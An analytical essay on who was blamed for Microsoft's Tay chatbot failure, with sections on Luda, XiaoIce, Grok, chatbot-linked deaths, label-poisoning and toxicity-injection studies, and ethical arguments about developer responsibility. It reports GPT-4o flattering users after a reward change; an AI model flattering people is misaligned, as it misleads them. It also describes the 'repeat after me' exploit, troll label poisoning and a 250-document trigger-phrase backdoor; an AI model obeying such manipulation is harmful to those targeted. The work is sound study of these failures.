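The percentages are rough. No whole number of stories out of 56 rounds to 40, 33 or 17 percent, so the researchers either rounded loosely or left a few stories out of some calculations.

More than twice as many stories blamed users as blamed Microsoft. The sample was small, so the gap was only about 12 stories, and the counts would have been equal if six of the stories that blamed users had blamed Microsoft instead. Stories that blamed users were also well short of a majority, since at least 43 percent of the stories blamed neither.

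The stories were more evenly divided about the cause. About 19 described an orchestrated attack, and about 18 said the software contributed to the failure, through either its learning code or the way it interacted with people. The researchers write that most of the news explained the event as an attack, which is wrong by their own numbers unless they meant only that this was the most common explanation. On these totals, journalists were readier to accept that the software helped cause the failure than to blame the company that wrote it.

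The figures on victims may matter more than the figures on culprits, because whom a story presents as the victim largely determines whom readers blame. About a third of the stories treated Tay as a victim of abuse, while only about seven identified the people Tay had insulted. If Tay is the victim, the blame falls mainly on the users who were cruel to it, and Microsoft looks negligent for leaving it unsupervised. Readers who see Jews, black people and women as the victims will also wonder who made Tay capable of insulting them.

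Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues also found that 21 percent of the stories, about 12, repeated remarks by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at Build, its annual developer conference, most often his wish to build technology that gets the best of humanity and not the worst. The researchers took this, together with the talk of an attack, as evidence that the press had adopted Microsoft's account. They connected it with Stahl's older study of *Time* magazine's coverage of early IBM personal computers, which found that the media tend to promote the industry's own definition of a new technology.

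Some journalists surely copied the description of an attack from Microsoft's statement, but they could have reached the same conclusion from message boards alone. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) attributed part of what Tay had learned to trolls on 4chan's politics board. Ethan Chiel, a technology writer whom Neff and Nagy quote, reported that people on 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, had explained there how they got Tay to repeat racist statements.

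The researchers object more strongly to what the coverage left out. About a third of the stories gave Tay's disconnection and Microsoft's apology as the outcome, as if that closed the matter. None discussed legal questions or what hate speech does to the people it targets. The researchers think users should be accountable for the messages they typed, but that responsibility for what Tay posted lies with the people who designed and released it.

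### What the sample missed

Seven of the 13 outlets publish in Spanish. The researchers started from a ranking of the most-read online newspapers in Spain and kept the general newspapers that had run at least two stories entirely about Tay. They added The Guardian, The New York Times, The Verge, Wired and ZDNet as foreign outlets regarded as references in Spain. The final list also includes the British edition of The Huffington Post, which the selection rules do not account for. The sample gives a reasonable picture of what a well-read person in Spain would have seen, but it leaves out much of the American press, including The Washington Post and BuzzFeed News, and can't support a claim about "the media" in general.

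The researchers say they collected stories from April to November 2016, but Tay launched on 23 March and Lee apologised two days later. New America cites stories about Tay in The Guardian and The Verge on 24 March and in Wired on 25 March. All three outlets are in the sample, but these stories predate the stated window. If the window is correct, the count missed the first and heaviest week of reporting and would describe later retellings, whose writers already had Microsoft's version and were more likely to use it.

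It seems more likely that the researchers got the dates wrong. The dozen stories that repeated Nadella's remarks probably appeared within a day or two of his speech at Build. In its report on Lee's apology, the BBC placed Build in the following week, at the very end of March. The researchers also get a date wrong elsewhere, putting Tay's launch on a Saturday instead of a Wednesday. Still, it is unclear which stories they counted.

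The researchers report the agreement score of 0.91 for sorting stories into frames. They give no separate score for coding who was responsible, which is the harder judgement and the one behind the 40 and 17 percent figures. They also acknowledge that a frame only implies responsibility, and call it a premise for attributing blame.

Frames from political reporting may be a poor fit for stories about a new technology. A quarter of the stories presented Tay as a mirror of the worst in humanity. None of the five frames captures that angle, and it appears in the results only as a "consequence" of the failure. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, has since proposed categories for news about new technology and applied them to two case studies of British coverage.

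### Headlines and the stories under them

A researcher who must classify each news story by the party it blamed will have trouble with stories that blamed two. Several of the best-known stories about Tay did, often naming one party in the headline and the other further down.

The Washington Post blamed trolls in its headline, but its reporter noted in the story that some of Tay's terrible replies had not come from users telling it to repeat their words, that Lee had not said what Microsoft overlooked, and that Zoë Quinn blamed the designers. The reporter also wrote that some users had persistently tried to teach Tay to support Gamergate, an online campaign that had targeted Quinn. Tay then began to answer questions about Gamergate with almost identical sentences condemning it, apparently because Microsoft staff had stepped in. If so, Microsoft could correct Tay on a chosen subject within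 hours.

In his headline, Chiel blamed 4chan and 8chan for turning the chatbot racist. Later in the article he wrote that "this is on Microsoft too", arguing that nobody should put an easily abused bot on a service with a massive harassment problem.

The title of MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) attributed the failure to Microsoft, though as an accident. The reporter called the company's explanation, that users had coordinated to corrupt Tay, "partly true", but described an exchange that it did not cover. On launch day, the reporter had mildly teased Tay in public, doubting that it could summarise an encyclopedia entry when it had already failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music or Taylor Swift's. Tay replied with a sentence accusing Swift of rape. The article concluded that neither the users' behaviour nor Tay's reactions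 should have surprised anyone at Microsoft.

The BBC's headline was about Microsoft's apology for a "racist chatbot fiasco", but its text focused on how cruel people on the internet can be and how tempting it was to corrupt the "well-meaning Tay". Chiel and The Washington Post had done the reverse.

Headlines probably reached many more people than the articles did. New America's notes list one from Wired that blamed readers for what happened to Tay and one from BuzzFeed News that blamed the internet. Together with the headlines in The Verge and The Washington Post, these blamed Twitter, the internet, trolls and readers for ruining Tay, and mentioned Microsoft mainly as its owner.

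These are only a few stories, and nobody appears to have compared headlines with texts across all the coverage. But these examples show a weakness in the count by Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues, who do not explain how their coders handled stories that blamed two parties. If coders could record only one party per story, Chiel's would count as blaming users, and his criticism of Microsoft would be left out of the figures.

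### The critics who blamed the design

Sinders (2016) criticised Microsoft's design in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, published on 24 March, the day after the launch and before Lee apologised. She tested and designed chatbot software for a living, and she regarded trolls as a normal part of the work. She argued that people push any new machine to see where it breaks, just as video game players run into walls to look for glitches. Developers need this because it shows them what their system can do beyond what they intended. In her view, assuming that users would be polite was therefore a gross mistake, and Microsoft had made it on Twitter, where women had long been harassed.

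Her best evidence was that Microsoft had given Tay special replies about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold, but not about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. Microsoft therefore knew that some subjects needed care and knew how to provide it. The gaps are hard to explain as a limit of the technology, and they look more like a failure to think about who else Tay might hurt.

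Sinders also assumed that many racist questions were training Tay to be more racist, which nobody outside Microsoft could confirm. Her conclusion does not depend on that assumption. She told makers "that's on you" if their bot is racist or if users can teach it to be, and she considered either one a design flaw.

Quinn, one of Tay's targets, also blamed its design. The Washington Post reported that another user had prompted the insult Tay sent her, but she complained about careless designers and "content neutral algorithms", meaning software that handles abuse like any other text. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues counted only about seven stories that treated people in her position as the ones harmed.

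Outlets including The Guardian and The Washington Post quoted Quinn within about a day of the launch. Journalists who blamed only the users after that were choosing one of two available accounts, even if they didn't realize it.

### Tay as a victim and Tay as a threat

Neff and Nagy studied public reaction by gathering 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 under hashtags such as #taytweets. They read the tweets for recurring themes, grouped them by wording and tone, noted their impressions and then met to compare them. Because they interpreted the tweets and did not count how many belonged to each theme, their article shows what kinds of reaction there were but not how common each was.

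Research found two broad reactions to Tay. In one, people saw Tay as a naive, vulnerable victim of the ugly side of humanity and blamed Twitter, millennials or society at large. One person wrote that if it takes a village to raise a child and the village is Twitter, the child turns out a vulgar, racist troll. Another said Tay had merely held up a mirror and asked why Microsoft should apologise.

Other people saw Tay as a threat. They compared it to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and to Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics. Some suspected a conspiracy in which Tay was learning people's weaknesses to control them.

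Someone who pities Tay will blame the users, while someone who fears it will blame runaway technology or imagine that Microsoft was far more cunning than it was. Both reactions leave little room for the charge that Microsoft was careless, though it had neglected to block a list of slurs. Neff and Nagy found both explanations unsatisfying and proposed a theory of "symbiotic agency", in which people and software act jointly.

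The way Neff and Nagy selected tweets may account for part of this. They kept tweets that referred to Tay's actions and personality, so someone who complained only about Microsoft's managers might not have qualified. But the pity for Tay closely resembles the "baby robot" of the press stories, and Neff and Nagy offer a plausible reason for it. Microsoft had designed Tay so that people would credit it with a personality and feelings, and people who did so would naturally feel sorry for it when strangers taught it to praise Hitler.

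### Luda and the private messages

Researchers have seldom counted how often later coverage blamed users or designers. Studies of AI in the news mostly map themes or sentiment, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). The largest study of press coverage of the South Korean chatbot Luda takes the same approach.

Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* describes the Luda scandal in stages. First, users posted guides on male-dominated forums explaining how to make Luda respond to sexual commands. Then people discovered that Luda made hateful remarks when asked for its opinion of lesbians or pregnant women. Finally, it emerged that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on private conversations from its dating-advice app, for which only one of the two partners had given any consent. Luda had begun to reveal real names, addresses and bank accounts to strangers.

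In *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot ‘Iruda’ Case and Its Implications*, Choi and Hong (2021) collected 1,553 stories through the news portal Naver. They kept 849 after removing duplicates, news round-ups, very short items and stories that Naver did not host. They then used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to assign each story to its most likely topic. Of the 849 stories, 340 date from 8 to 12 January 2021, when the scandal peaked. Among these, 61 (18 percent) were about users' sexual harassment of Luda, 81 were about its discriminatory remarks, and 112 were about the collection or leaking of private data.

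Coverage then shifted further toward the company. In the next three days, 140 of 256 stories concerned Scatter Lab's decision to destroy the model and its database. From 16 January to 9 February, the largest topic, with 66 of 247 stories, was a group lawsuit by people whose data had leaked. The harassment of Luda was no longer a separate topic, although a quarrel between men and women over sexual fan fiction about pop idols was.

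Attention therefore moved from what users had done to what the company had done, but the topic of a story does not show whom it blamed. A story about the harassment might well criticise Scatter Lab for giving a chatbot the persona of a 20-year-old woman. According to *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, a Korea Times report (Lee, 2021), both developers and users had cause for reflection. The shift also does not prove that Korean journalists were more critical of companies than those who covered Tay, because the Korean journalists had since learned that the leaked messages belonged to real people, who could go to court, and that trolls had not collected them.

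### Stories about deaths, and about Grok

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, examined 71 news stories, mostly from the United States, about 36 cases in which people died or fell ill after using chatbots. In the 61 stories where they could code a main cause, it was the behaviour of the AI system in 45, the company or its design choices in eight, mixed or unclear in six, and a failure of regulation or of the platform in two. They report no category for the user.

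This is almost the reverse of the coverage of Tay, most likely because the user was now the one harmed. In 35 of the 61 stories the outcome was suicide, and few journalists would portray a teenager who had died as a troll.

Journalists who named the chatbot as the cause did not thereby clear the company. Of the 45 stories with recorded information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and 51 out of 60 contained calls for regulation. Yet only eight gave the company's choices as the main cause. The Present Age's commentary *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* objects to this focus on the chatbot. It argues that when a car's brakes fail, reporters investigate the manufacturer, and nobody publishes a headline in which the car apologises. On this view, a story that treats a chatbot as an independent actor protects its maker, as the "baby robot" stories protected Microsoft. That may be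 too harsh on the journalists here, because "AI system behaviour" is a broad label, and a family that accuses a chatbot of encouraging a suicide is usually also accusing the company of building it badly.

All 71 stories in the sample date from the four months after mid-September 2025, when lawsuits were keeping the subject in the news, although the search went back to November 2022. Journalists relied mostly on chat logs and screenshots, and only one story cited police or medical records as its main evidence. More than half prudently called the causal link "alleged", but only four explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation.

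No comparable count of blame seems to exist for Bing Chat or Grok, and studies of wider coverage give only indirect evidence. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. In Austria, *Responsibility networks in media discourses on automation* (Saurwein, Brantner and Möck, 2023) compared coverage of social media algorithms with coverage of "social companions", a category that includes social robots. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *media coverage of risks and responsibility in the automation debate*, journalists clearly assigned the greatest responsibility for algorithms to the internet platforms, but presented companions as a challenge for society, the economy and research. If journalists cover chatbots as they cover companions,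 chatbot makers may face less scrutiny than social media companies do.

A few sources suggest that the reaction was harsher when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. The Blue Square Alliance, an advocacy group, analysed posts on X and found mainly disgust and fear, though these emotions do not show whom people blamed. The headline of Burke's (2025) report for the German broadcaster DW, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, named the chatbot and its owner but not users. PolitiFact traced the posts to Grok's training material and to its instructions, which xAI had begun to publish. Reporters covering Tay had no published instructions to consult.

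## What technical evidence says about users, data and design

Within days of Tay's launch, two bloggers had read through the conversations in which its worst posts appeared. Both concluded that trolls had dictated the posts word for word and had taught Tay nothing. If they were right, the most common explanation of the failure, that Tay learned from trolls, is wrong. In that case, the trolls chose the words, Microsoft gave strangers a way to publish them under its name, and the training data had little to do with the failure.

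### The "repeat after me" command

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes about computer security, described in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) how users dictated offensive posts to Tay. A user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed to try, the user typed something offensive, and Tay posted it. The user could then share a screenshot of only the last step, which made it look as if Tay had come up with the sentence. Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of posts and that dictation almost always caused the objectionable ones. But he published only a small, non-random sample, so readers can't check the proportion.

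Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, followed the same lead to 4chan and worked out a timeline. The first thread about Tay on the site's politics board began at 11:00 on 23 March. For almost six hours, people there sent Tay abuse more or less at random, apparently without knowing how it worked. They got some laughs, but Thomas saw no sign that they had changed how Tay talked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the command by accident, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on the board with a demonstration.

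This is the best evidence against the idea that Tay learned to be hateful. If Tay could learn from abuse, six hours of it should have had some effect. But it isn't conclusive, because Microsoft might have updated Tay in batches, with a delay. The timeline also fits Peter Lee's description of a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, if the command was the vulnerability he meant. The coordination was modest, though, since one person had found the command and another told a crowd about it.

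Thomas first wrote that Tay had absorbed the dictated phrases into its language system and could reuse and recombine them in later conversations. He withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none. In his revised view, Tay repeated the text once, on command, and people then spread it. His failure to find examples is only weak evidence against reuse, because Tay had posted more than 90,000 times and Microsoft was deleting the worst posts.

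Thomas also guessed that a developer had written the command as a fixed rule and that nobody had removed it before the launch, because it seemed too much like an order to have come from a system that had learned small talk. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced it to ALICE, a free library of hand-written rules for chatbots. A set of ALICE rules descended from a 2001 version had entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and he inferred that Microsoft had used this library or a similar one.

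Thomas's evidence is weaker than a "smoking gun". In the rules he cited, the answer to "repeat after me" was a refusal to play word games. When he typed the phrase into a public version of ALICE, it answered with three dots. Only "repeat this" made ALICE repeat anything, so neither version repeated text in response to "repeat after me" the way Tay did. Repeating is an obvious trick for a chatbot, and someone at Microsoft could have added it on purpose. Ottenheimer presented Thomas's work as scientific proof, but Thomas noted that he had never seen Tay's code or test results and might be wrong.

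What Microsoft did wrong depends on where the command came from. If it was a leftover, the company failed at quality assurance by not finding it before release. Thomas thought this was the real cause, and pointed out that Lee had apologised for a different failing, not foreseeing an attack. If the command was deliberate, somebody chose to let strangers dictate posts to Tay a year after Coca-Cola's bot had posted lines from *Mein Kampf*.

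### The replies that nobody dictated

Some offensive posts don't fit this account. The best known is Tay's reply that Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Thomas looked up the conversation in Google's saved copy and accepted that nobody had dictated the reply. Ottenheimer dismissed it as an illogical sentence that The Guardian had searched hard to find, but that doesn't explain where it came from.

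Tay made other remarks that nobody had asked it to repeat. The Verge found that when people sent Tay the name "Bruce Jenner", it sometimes called Caitlyn Jenner a hero and at other times denied that she was a real woman. Its reply about Taylor Swift to a reporter for MIT Technology Review was another example.

Thomas thought the Gervais sentence was an ordinary mistake by a program drawing on a large body of text. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. That answer has the same construction and is just as meaningless, but few people would have taken a screenshot of it.

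Smerity went further and argued that Tay was toxic before it was released. One reply that people had admired as witty duplicated a response from a month earlier, so launch-day users can't have taught it to Tay. Smerity believed that most of the replies that drew attention, whether clever or offensive, were near copies of older text, but gave no count, and the example shown was harmless. Microsoft had described Tay's data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered". If Smerity was right about the offensive replies, the filtering was poor and would have been easy to improve. Smerity suggested removing anything that discussed Hitler, because no public relations department would let its staff tweet about him.

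Many experts at the time assumed that Tay had learned from trolls. Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, compared it to a parrot picking up bad words in a seedy bar, in a TechRepublic article preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. In another article in the database, the technologist Dennis Mortensen gave a reason for the assumption. He argued that Tay could not have discussed the weather or the news from a fixed store of data, because it had to pick up each day's events that day. This explains why Microsoft might have wanted live learning, but a program can look up the weather without learning how to talk from its users.

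The learning explanation has since appeared in security reference works. PromptRiskDB includes an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, that combines the two accounts. According to the entry, trolls used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's data, and Tay then repeated the language to innocent users without prompting. Thomas made and withdrew roughly the same claim in March 2016.

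Microsoft could probably settle the matter by checking its records to see whether the words of each offensive post first appeared in the source text, in a message from the same user or in a message from somebody else. The company has never published the cause. On the available evidence, users probably dictated most of the worst posts through a feature that should not have been open to them. A smaller number probably came from badly filtered source text. Live learning may have contributed nothing, though outsiders are least able to judge its role.

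### Why XiaoIce did not turn nasty

People who blame the users also argue that XiaoIce had run in China on much the same software without a comparable scandal, so the users must have made the difference. *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, encourages the comparison by listing a 2016 American release among the versions of XiaoIce. This is presumably Tay, although Zo also came out that year.

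The argument works only if the two cases were otherwise alike, and they differed a great deal. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who pointed to censorship. Chinese censors delete forbidden messages, and people hold back because they could lose their accounts. XiaoIce's users may therefore have behaved better than Tay's without being any nicer.

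XiaoIce also had filters. Lui (2016) reported on them in November in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, after journalists had found that XiaoIce dodged questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and Donald Trump. When one question contained the words "topple the Communist Party", XiaoIce replied that it would be stupid to answer because the user would take a screenshot. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed "filtering on a range of topics" but would not name the topics.

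*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes further precautions. Microsoft trained the program that ranked XiaoIce's possible replies on examples graded from 0 to 2, where a 2 meant an empathetic answer that suited XiaoIce's persona and would keep the conversation going. A reply had to pass a set score before XiaoIce could use it. If a message contained improper content, XiaoIce could reply with a line written by Microsoft's staff, such as a suggestion to change the subject. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes a passage in which XiaoIce's designers wrote that they had carefully cleaned its databases.

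All of this dates from after Tay, so Microsoft may have added some of the precautions in response to Tay. If they were already in place in March 2016, the comparison counts against Microsoft, because it would have known how to build a guarded chatbot but released a less guarded one on a rougher site.

XiaoIce's record was also flawed by Chinese standards. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed it from the messaging service QQ, according to Reuters' *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017). A screenshot had shown the bot, under the name XiaoBing, telling users that its dream was to go to America, a statement that would not have led an American company to withdraw a product.

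Nobody put the same unchanged program in front of both publics, so the comparison can't separate the users' contribution from that of the censors, the filters and the source text.

### What cleaner data can and cannot do

Several experiments have tested what happens when a model learns from cleaner text, and Dinan and colleagues review the results. In 2018 Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser trained a simple conversational model on data that they had filtered partly by machine. The filtering reduced the model's offensive output, but when users abused it, some of its replies still read as flirtatious, and it sometimes responded aggressively. In 2020 Samuel Gehman and colleagues found something similar in language models more generally. Keeping offensive text out of the training data may reduce how often a model produces it unprompted, but certain prompts can still draw it out.

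Dinan and colleagues expect better data and modelling to help with a chatbot that starts the abuse, but to do much less for one that goes along with an abusive user, because avoiding the second failure requires the chatbot to recognise what is happening in the conversation. Cleaning the training data probably helps less with this because removing insults also removes examples of people responding to them.

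Microsoft had made its chatbot Zo avoid politics and religion, but when researchers told it that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied, "Heck women:(". The researchers' message contained no slur or obviously forbidden topic, so a list of banned words would not have blocked it.

Adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison reported in 2021 that further training on a small, carefully chosen set of texts could limit toxic output. Dinan and colleagues also blame the way developers measured success. Developers usually assessed how human or engaging a chatbot seemed, and an insulting reply can score well on both.

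Given these results, blaming the data is a weak defence for a company. The results also limit how far a company can be blamed for not cleaning its data, since users could still have provoked a chatbot trained on thoroughly cleaned data.

### Telling helpers from trolls

A company that wants its system to learn from the public has to decide which users to trust. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe SafetyMix, a test of this problem that they built at Meta. It tests a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, rather than a chatbot. The classifier learns from messages that users have labelled, so a troll can sabotage it by labelling messages wrongly.

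The trolls in SafetyMix are artificial. The researchers took messages that paid workers had written and labelled, divided 200 of them among invented users, about ten per user, and corrupted some of the labels. In the main test, half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time, so about 40 percent of the labels were false. The researchers tested the trained classifier on 1,000 new messages.

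When all the users were helpers, the classifier's error rate was 4 percent. When half were trolls, it rose to 31 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The researchers knew which labels were false, and when they removed exactly those, the rate fell to 8 percent. It stayed above 4 percent because the classifier now had fewer examples to learn from.

A real company doesn't know which labels are false, but it can train a model on part of the data, have it predict the labels in the rest, and treat disagreements as suspicious. Ju and colleagues tried several filters based on this idea. One removed individual labels that disagreed with the model. Another removed everything from any user with too many disagreements. A combined filter removed the worst users, then removed suspicious labels from everyone else.

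| Filter | Error with helpers only | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter did best against ordinary trolls, at 12 percent. People who give false labels tend to do so repeatedly, so their record identifies them even when a single label doesn't. Removing users entirely was excessive, because even trolls give some correct labels that the classifier could have used. Three of the four filters made results slightly worse when there were no trolls, because they discarded honest users' labels.

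The trust score in the table is a more gradual way to use someone's record. For each labelled message $x$, the filter calculates

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other messages, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the message gets relative to those other messages. The filter removes any message whose score falls below a threshold.

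Suppose Ann and Bob each label a borderline joke as safe, and the model gives it a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. Then $f$ is 0.4 for both labels. Ann's other labels mostly agree with the model and average 0.8, while Bob's average 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, Ann's label scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and Bob's scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If the threshold is 0.5, the filter keeps Ann's label and drops Bob's, whereas using $f$ alone would drop both.

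The filter's weakness is that it measures trust by agreement with the model. Ju and colleagues' "gaslight" trolls exploit this by sending only abusive messages that are hard to recognise, such as ones with no swear words, and labelling them all as safe. Suppose the model gives such a message only a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. The troll's false label then gets an $f$ of 0.8. Ann's correct label for the same message gets 0.2, so she begins to look like a troll. In the tests, the trust score caught only 7 percent of the gaslight trolls' false labels, and most of the labels it removed were not theirs.

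Removing whole users worked even worse against gaslight trolls. It raised the error rate from 21 to 38 percent, although everything it removed came from trolls and it caught 63 percent of their false labels. Ju and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the kind of message these trolls mislabelled, so even a perfect filter would leave the classifier with nothing to learn from. None of their filters did better against these trolls than using no filter.

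### How badly the public behaves

The researchers chose to make half the users in SafetyMix trolls. For real-world data, they used public conversations with BlenderBot 3, whose users had promised not to provoke it into being offensive. Paid workers judged 31 percent of the users' messages to be poor, meaning off-topic, nonsensical, rude or otherwise bad. Of those, 42 percent were rude or inappropriate, or about 13 percent of all messages.

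That is a high rate of rudeness for people who had agreed to behave, and it supports the critics who called Tay's treatment foreseeable. But a few active users can write a large share of the messages, so the figure doesn't mean that 13 percent of users were trolls. Someone who swears at a chatbot for losing track of the question may also have no plan to corrupt it.

Ju and colleagues also tried their filters on 527 messages from 81 of these conversations. Judging people by their record again worked better than judging each message alone. But the users had not labelled the messages, so a system learning from these conversations would treat every message as acceptable. Ju and colleagues note that this resembles the gaslight case, which their filters could not handle.

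In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tested how much abusive conversations change chatbots that learn from them. They generated thousands of conversations, with other chatbots playing the ordinary users, made a set share of the conversations abusive, and retrained two small chatbots on the result. When 1 percent of the conversations were abusive, at most 0.2 percent of replies to ordinary messages were toxic. The highest figure was 3.4 percent when 10 percent of the conversations were abusive, and 22 percent when 30 percent were.

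That last figure comes from the weaker of the two chatbots under the most effective of three kinds of abuse. Under the same abuse, the other chatbot, an early BlenderBot that Meta had trained on conversations chosen to show qualities such as empathy, gave toxic replies to 7.6 percent of ordinary messages. The difference therefore comes from the chatbots, though they differed in size as well as in training.

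By these numbers, a minority of rude users would make a chatbot of this kind noticeably worse, but would not make it express Nazi views overnight. That is another reason to doubt that Tay learned its worst posts in a single day. The comparison is loose, though, because Tay may have worked differently. If it looked up stored replies, as XiaoIce did, one bad sentence in the store would have been enough for it to post that sentence to a stranger. Weeks and colleagues nonetheless treat Tay as a victim of this kind of attack, while acknowledging that the incident yielded little technical information.

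The number of bad documents may matter more than their share of the training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number needed stayed roughly the same for models of very different sizes, even though the larger ones had learned from far more text. So a company can't assume that a huge amount of ordinary text will cancel the effect of a few hundred malicious documents. But producing gibberish on cue is a much simpler change than acquiring a prejudice, so the result is weak evidence of how many hateful posts it takes to make a chatbot hateful.

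### Flattery that users asked for

In the spring of 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, without any sabotage. OpenAI had added ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signal for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. A reward signal is a score used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely than others.

Much depended on the weight the company gave those clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user shares a bad business plan. A frank answer gets 8 out of 10 from the original signal and 4 from the thumbs ratings, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the thumbs ratings count for a tenth of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If the same ratings count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.

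Filters like Meta's would have been little use here because they are designed to detect people who give false labels, and most of these users were probably giving their honest opinion of an answer they liked.

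## Arguments about who should answer for a chatbot

People can agree on what caused a chatbot's post and still disagree about who should answer for it. Even if everyone accepted that trolls had dictated Tay's worst posts through a carelessly designed feature, some would blame Microsoft, others would blame the trolls, and a few would say that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

An invented case makes the arguments easier to compare. A company runs a chatbot called Pip, which posts its replies publicly on a social network and keeps learning from its conversations. Three people send Pip the same half-finished sentence about Roma people. Each time, Pip completes it by calling them thieves, and Roma people on the network see the reply. The first person is a troll who has seen Pip do this before and wants to hurt Roma readers. The second copied the sentence from a stranger's post without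 reading it properly. The third is testing whether Pip's filter works and plans to tell the company.

In each case, the user supplied the sentence and the company supplied Pip, so the causal contributions do not change. The cases differ only in what the users intended and how much care they took.

### Extra care for software that learns in public

The fullest case against Microsoft comes from three computer ethicists, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

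1. Software that learns from the public changes after release in ways that its developers can't predict.
2. The developers know this before they release it.
3. People who release something that they know may behave in unexpected and harmful ways must limit the harm in advance.
4. Developers who fail to do so are therefore at fault, even if they could not have foreseen the particular failure.

Peter Lee took responsibility for not foreseeing one kind of attack. Miller and colleagues write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", adapting the legal maxim about ignorance of the law. By that argument, it hardly matters whether Lee could have foreseen the attack, because Microsoft should have expected Tay to do something that nobody expected. Miller and colleagues had made the same point in 2008, when they called ignorance of a program's future behavior an ethical lapse in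 itself, shared by everybody who buys, trains or deploys the software. In 2011 they added that they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

They think ordinary software is different because its code stays the same after release. When users report a fault, somebody on the team understands the code well enough to explain the fault and repair it. Probably nobody understands a neural network that well if it keeps changing while people use it, so a company can't rely on fixing problems as they come up.

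Miller and colleagues regard live human monitoring, especially in the first 24 hours, as the minimum that Microsoft owed the public. They write that it would have kept the public from seeing any of the offensive posts. That would be true only if staff approved each post before it appeared, because people could read a post before staff deleted it. Prior approval would also have discouraged the trolls, who would have seen their slurs produce no result and perhaps concluded that Tay was immune.

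Whether people could practically check a bot's posts depends on how fast it posts. Boing Boing (2016) quoted Rob Dubbin, who regularly deleted offensive tweets by his own bot, Olivia Taters, and described the work as "policing at a small scale". The number of posts coming from Tay shocked him. But if a reviewer needs ten seconds per post, checking 100 posts a minute takes about 17 people at a time. Microsoft, unlike a hobbyist, could have afforded that for a day. It could also have made Tay post less.

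Designers also had easier options. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) mentioned stopping Tay from using newly learned material in public, though it argued that no such fix would solve the underlying problem, which was that Tay did not understand what it was saying. Miller and colleagues point to Candid, a social app whose software learned to rate users' posts and held back the most negative ones. Because the software learned from conversation but wrote nothing itself, a mistake could do little more than block someone's post.

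They also argue more broadly that developers should control what the software learns from at first, be open about what they don't know, and test it for longer than ordinary software. They call for better regulation too, including something like the boards that review university experiments on people.

The argument's weak point is its first premise, because Tay may not have learned from the public at all. If a fixed "repeat after me" rule produced most of the worst posts, Microsoft could have predicted them exactly. It would still be at fault, but for missing a problem that ordinary testing would have found.

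The premise also doesn't fit frozen models as it stands, since they don't change after release, but a weaker version does. The developers of a large frozen model can't predict all of its replies either, and they usually can't trace a bad reply to a line of code. However, they can test the same model that the public will use.

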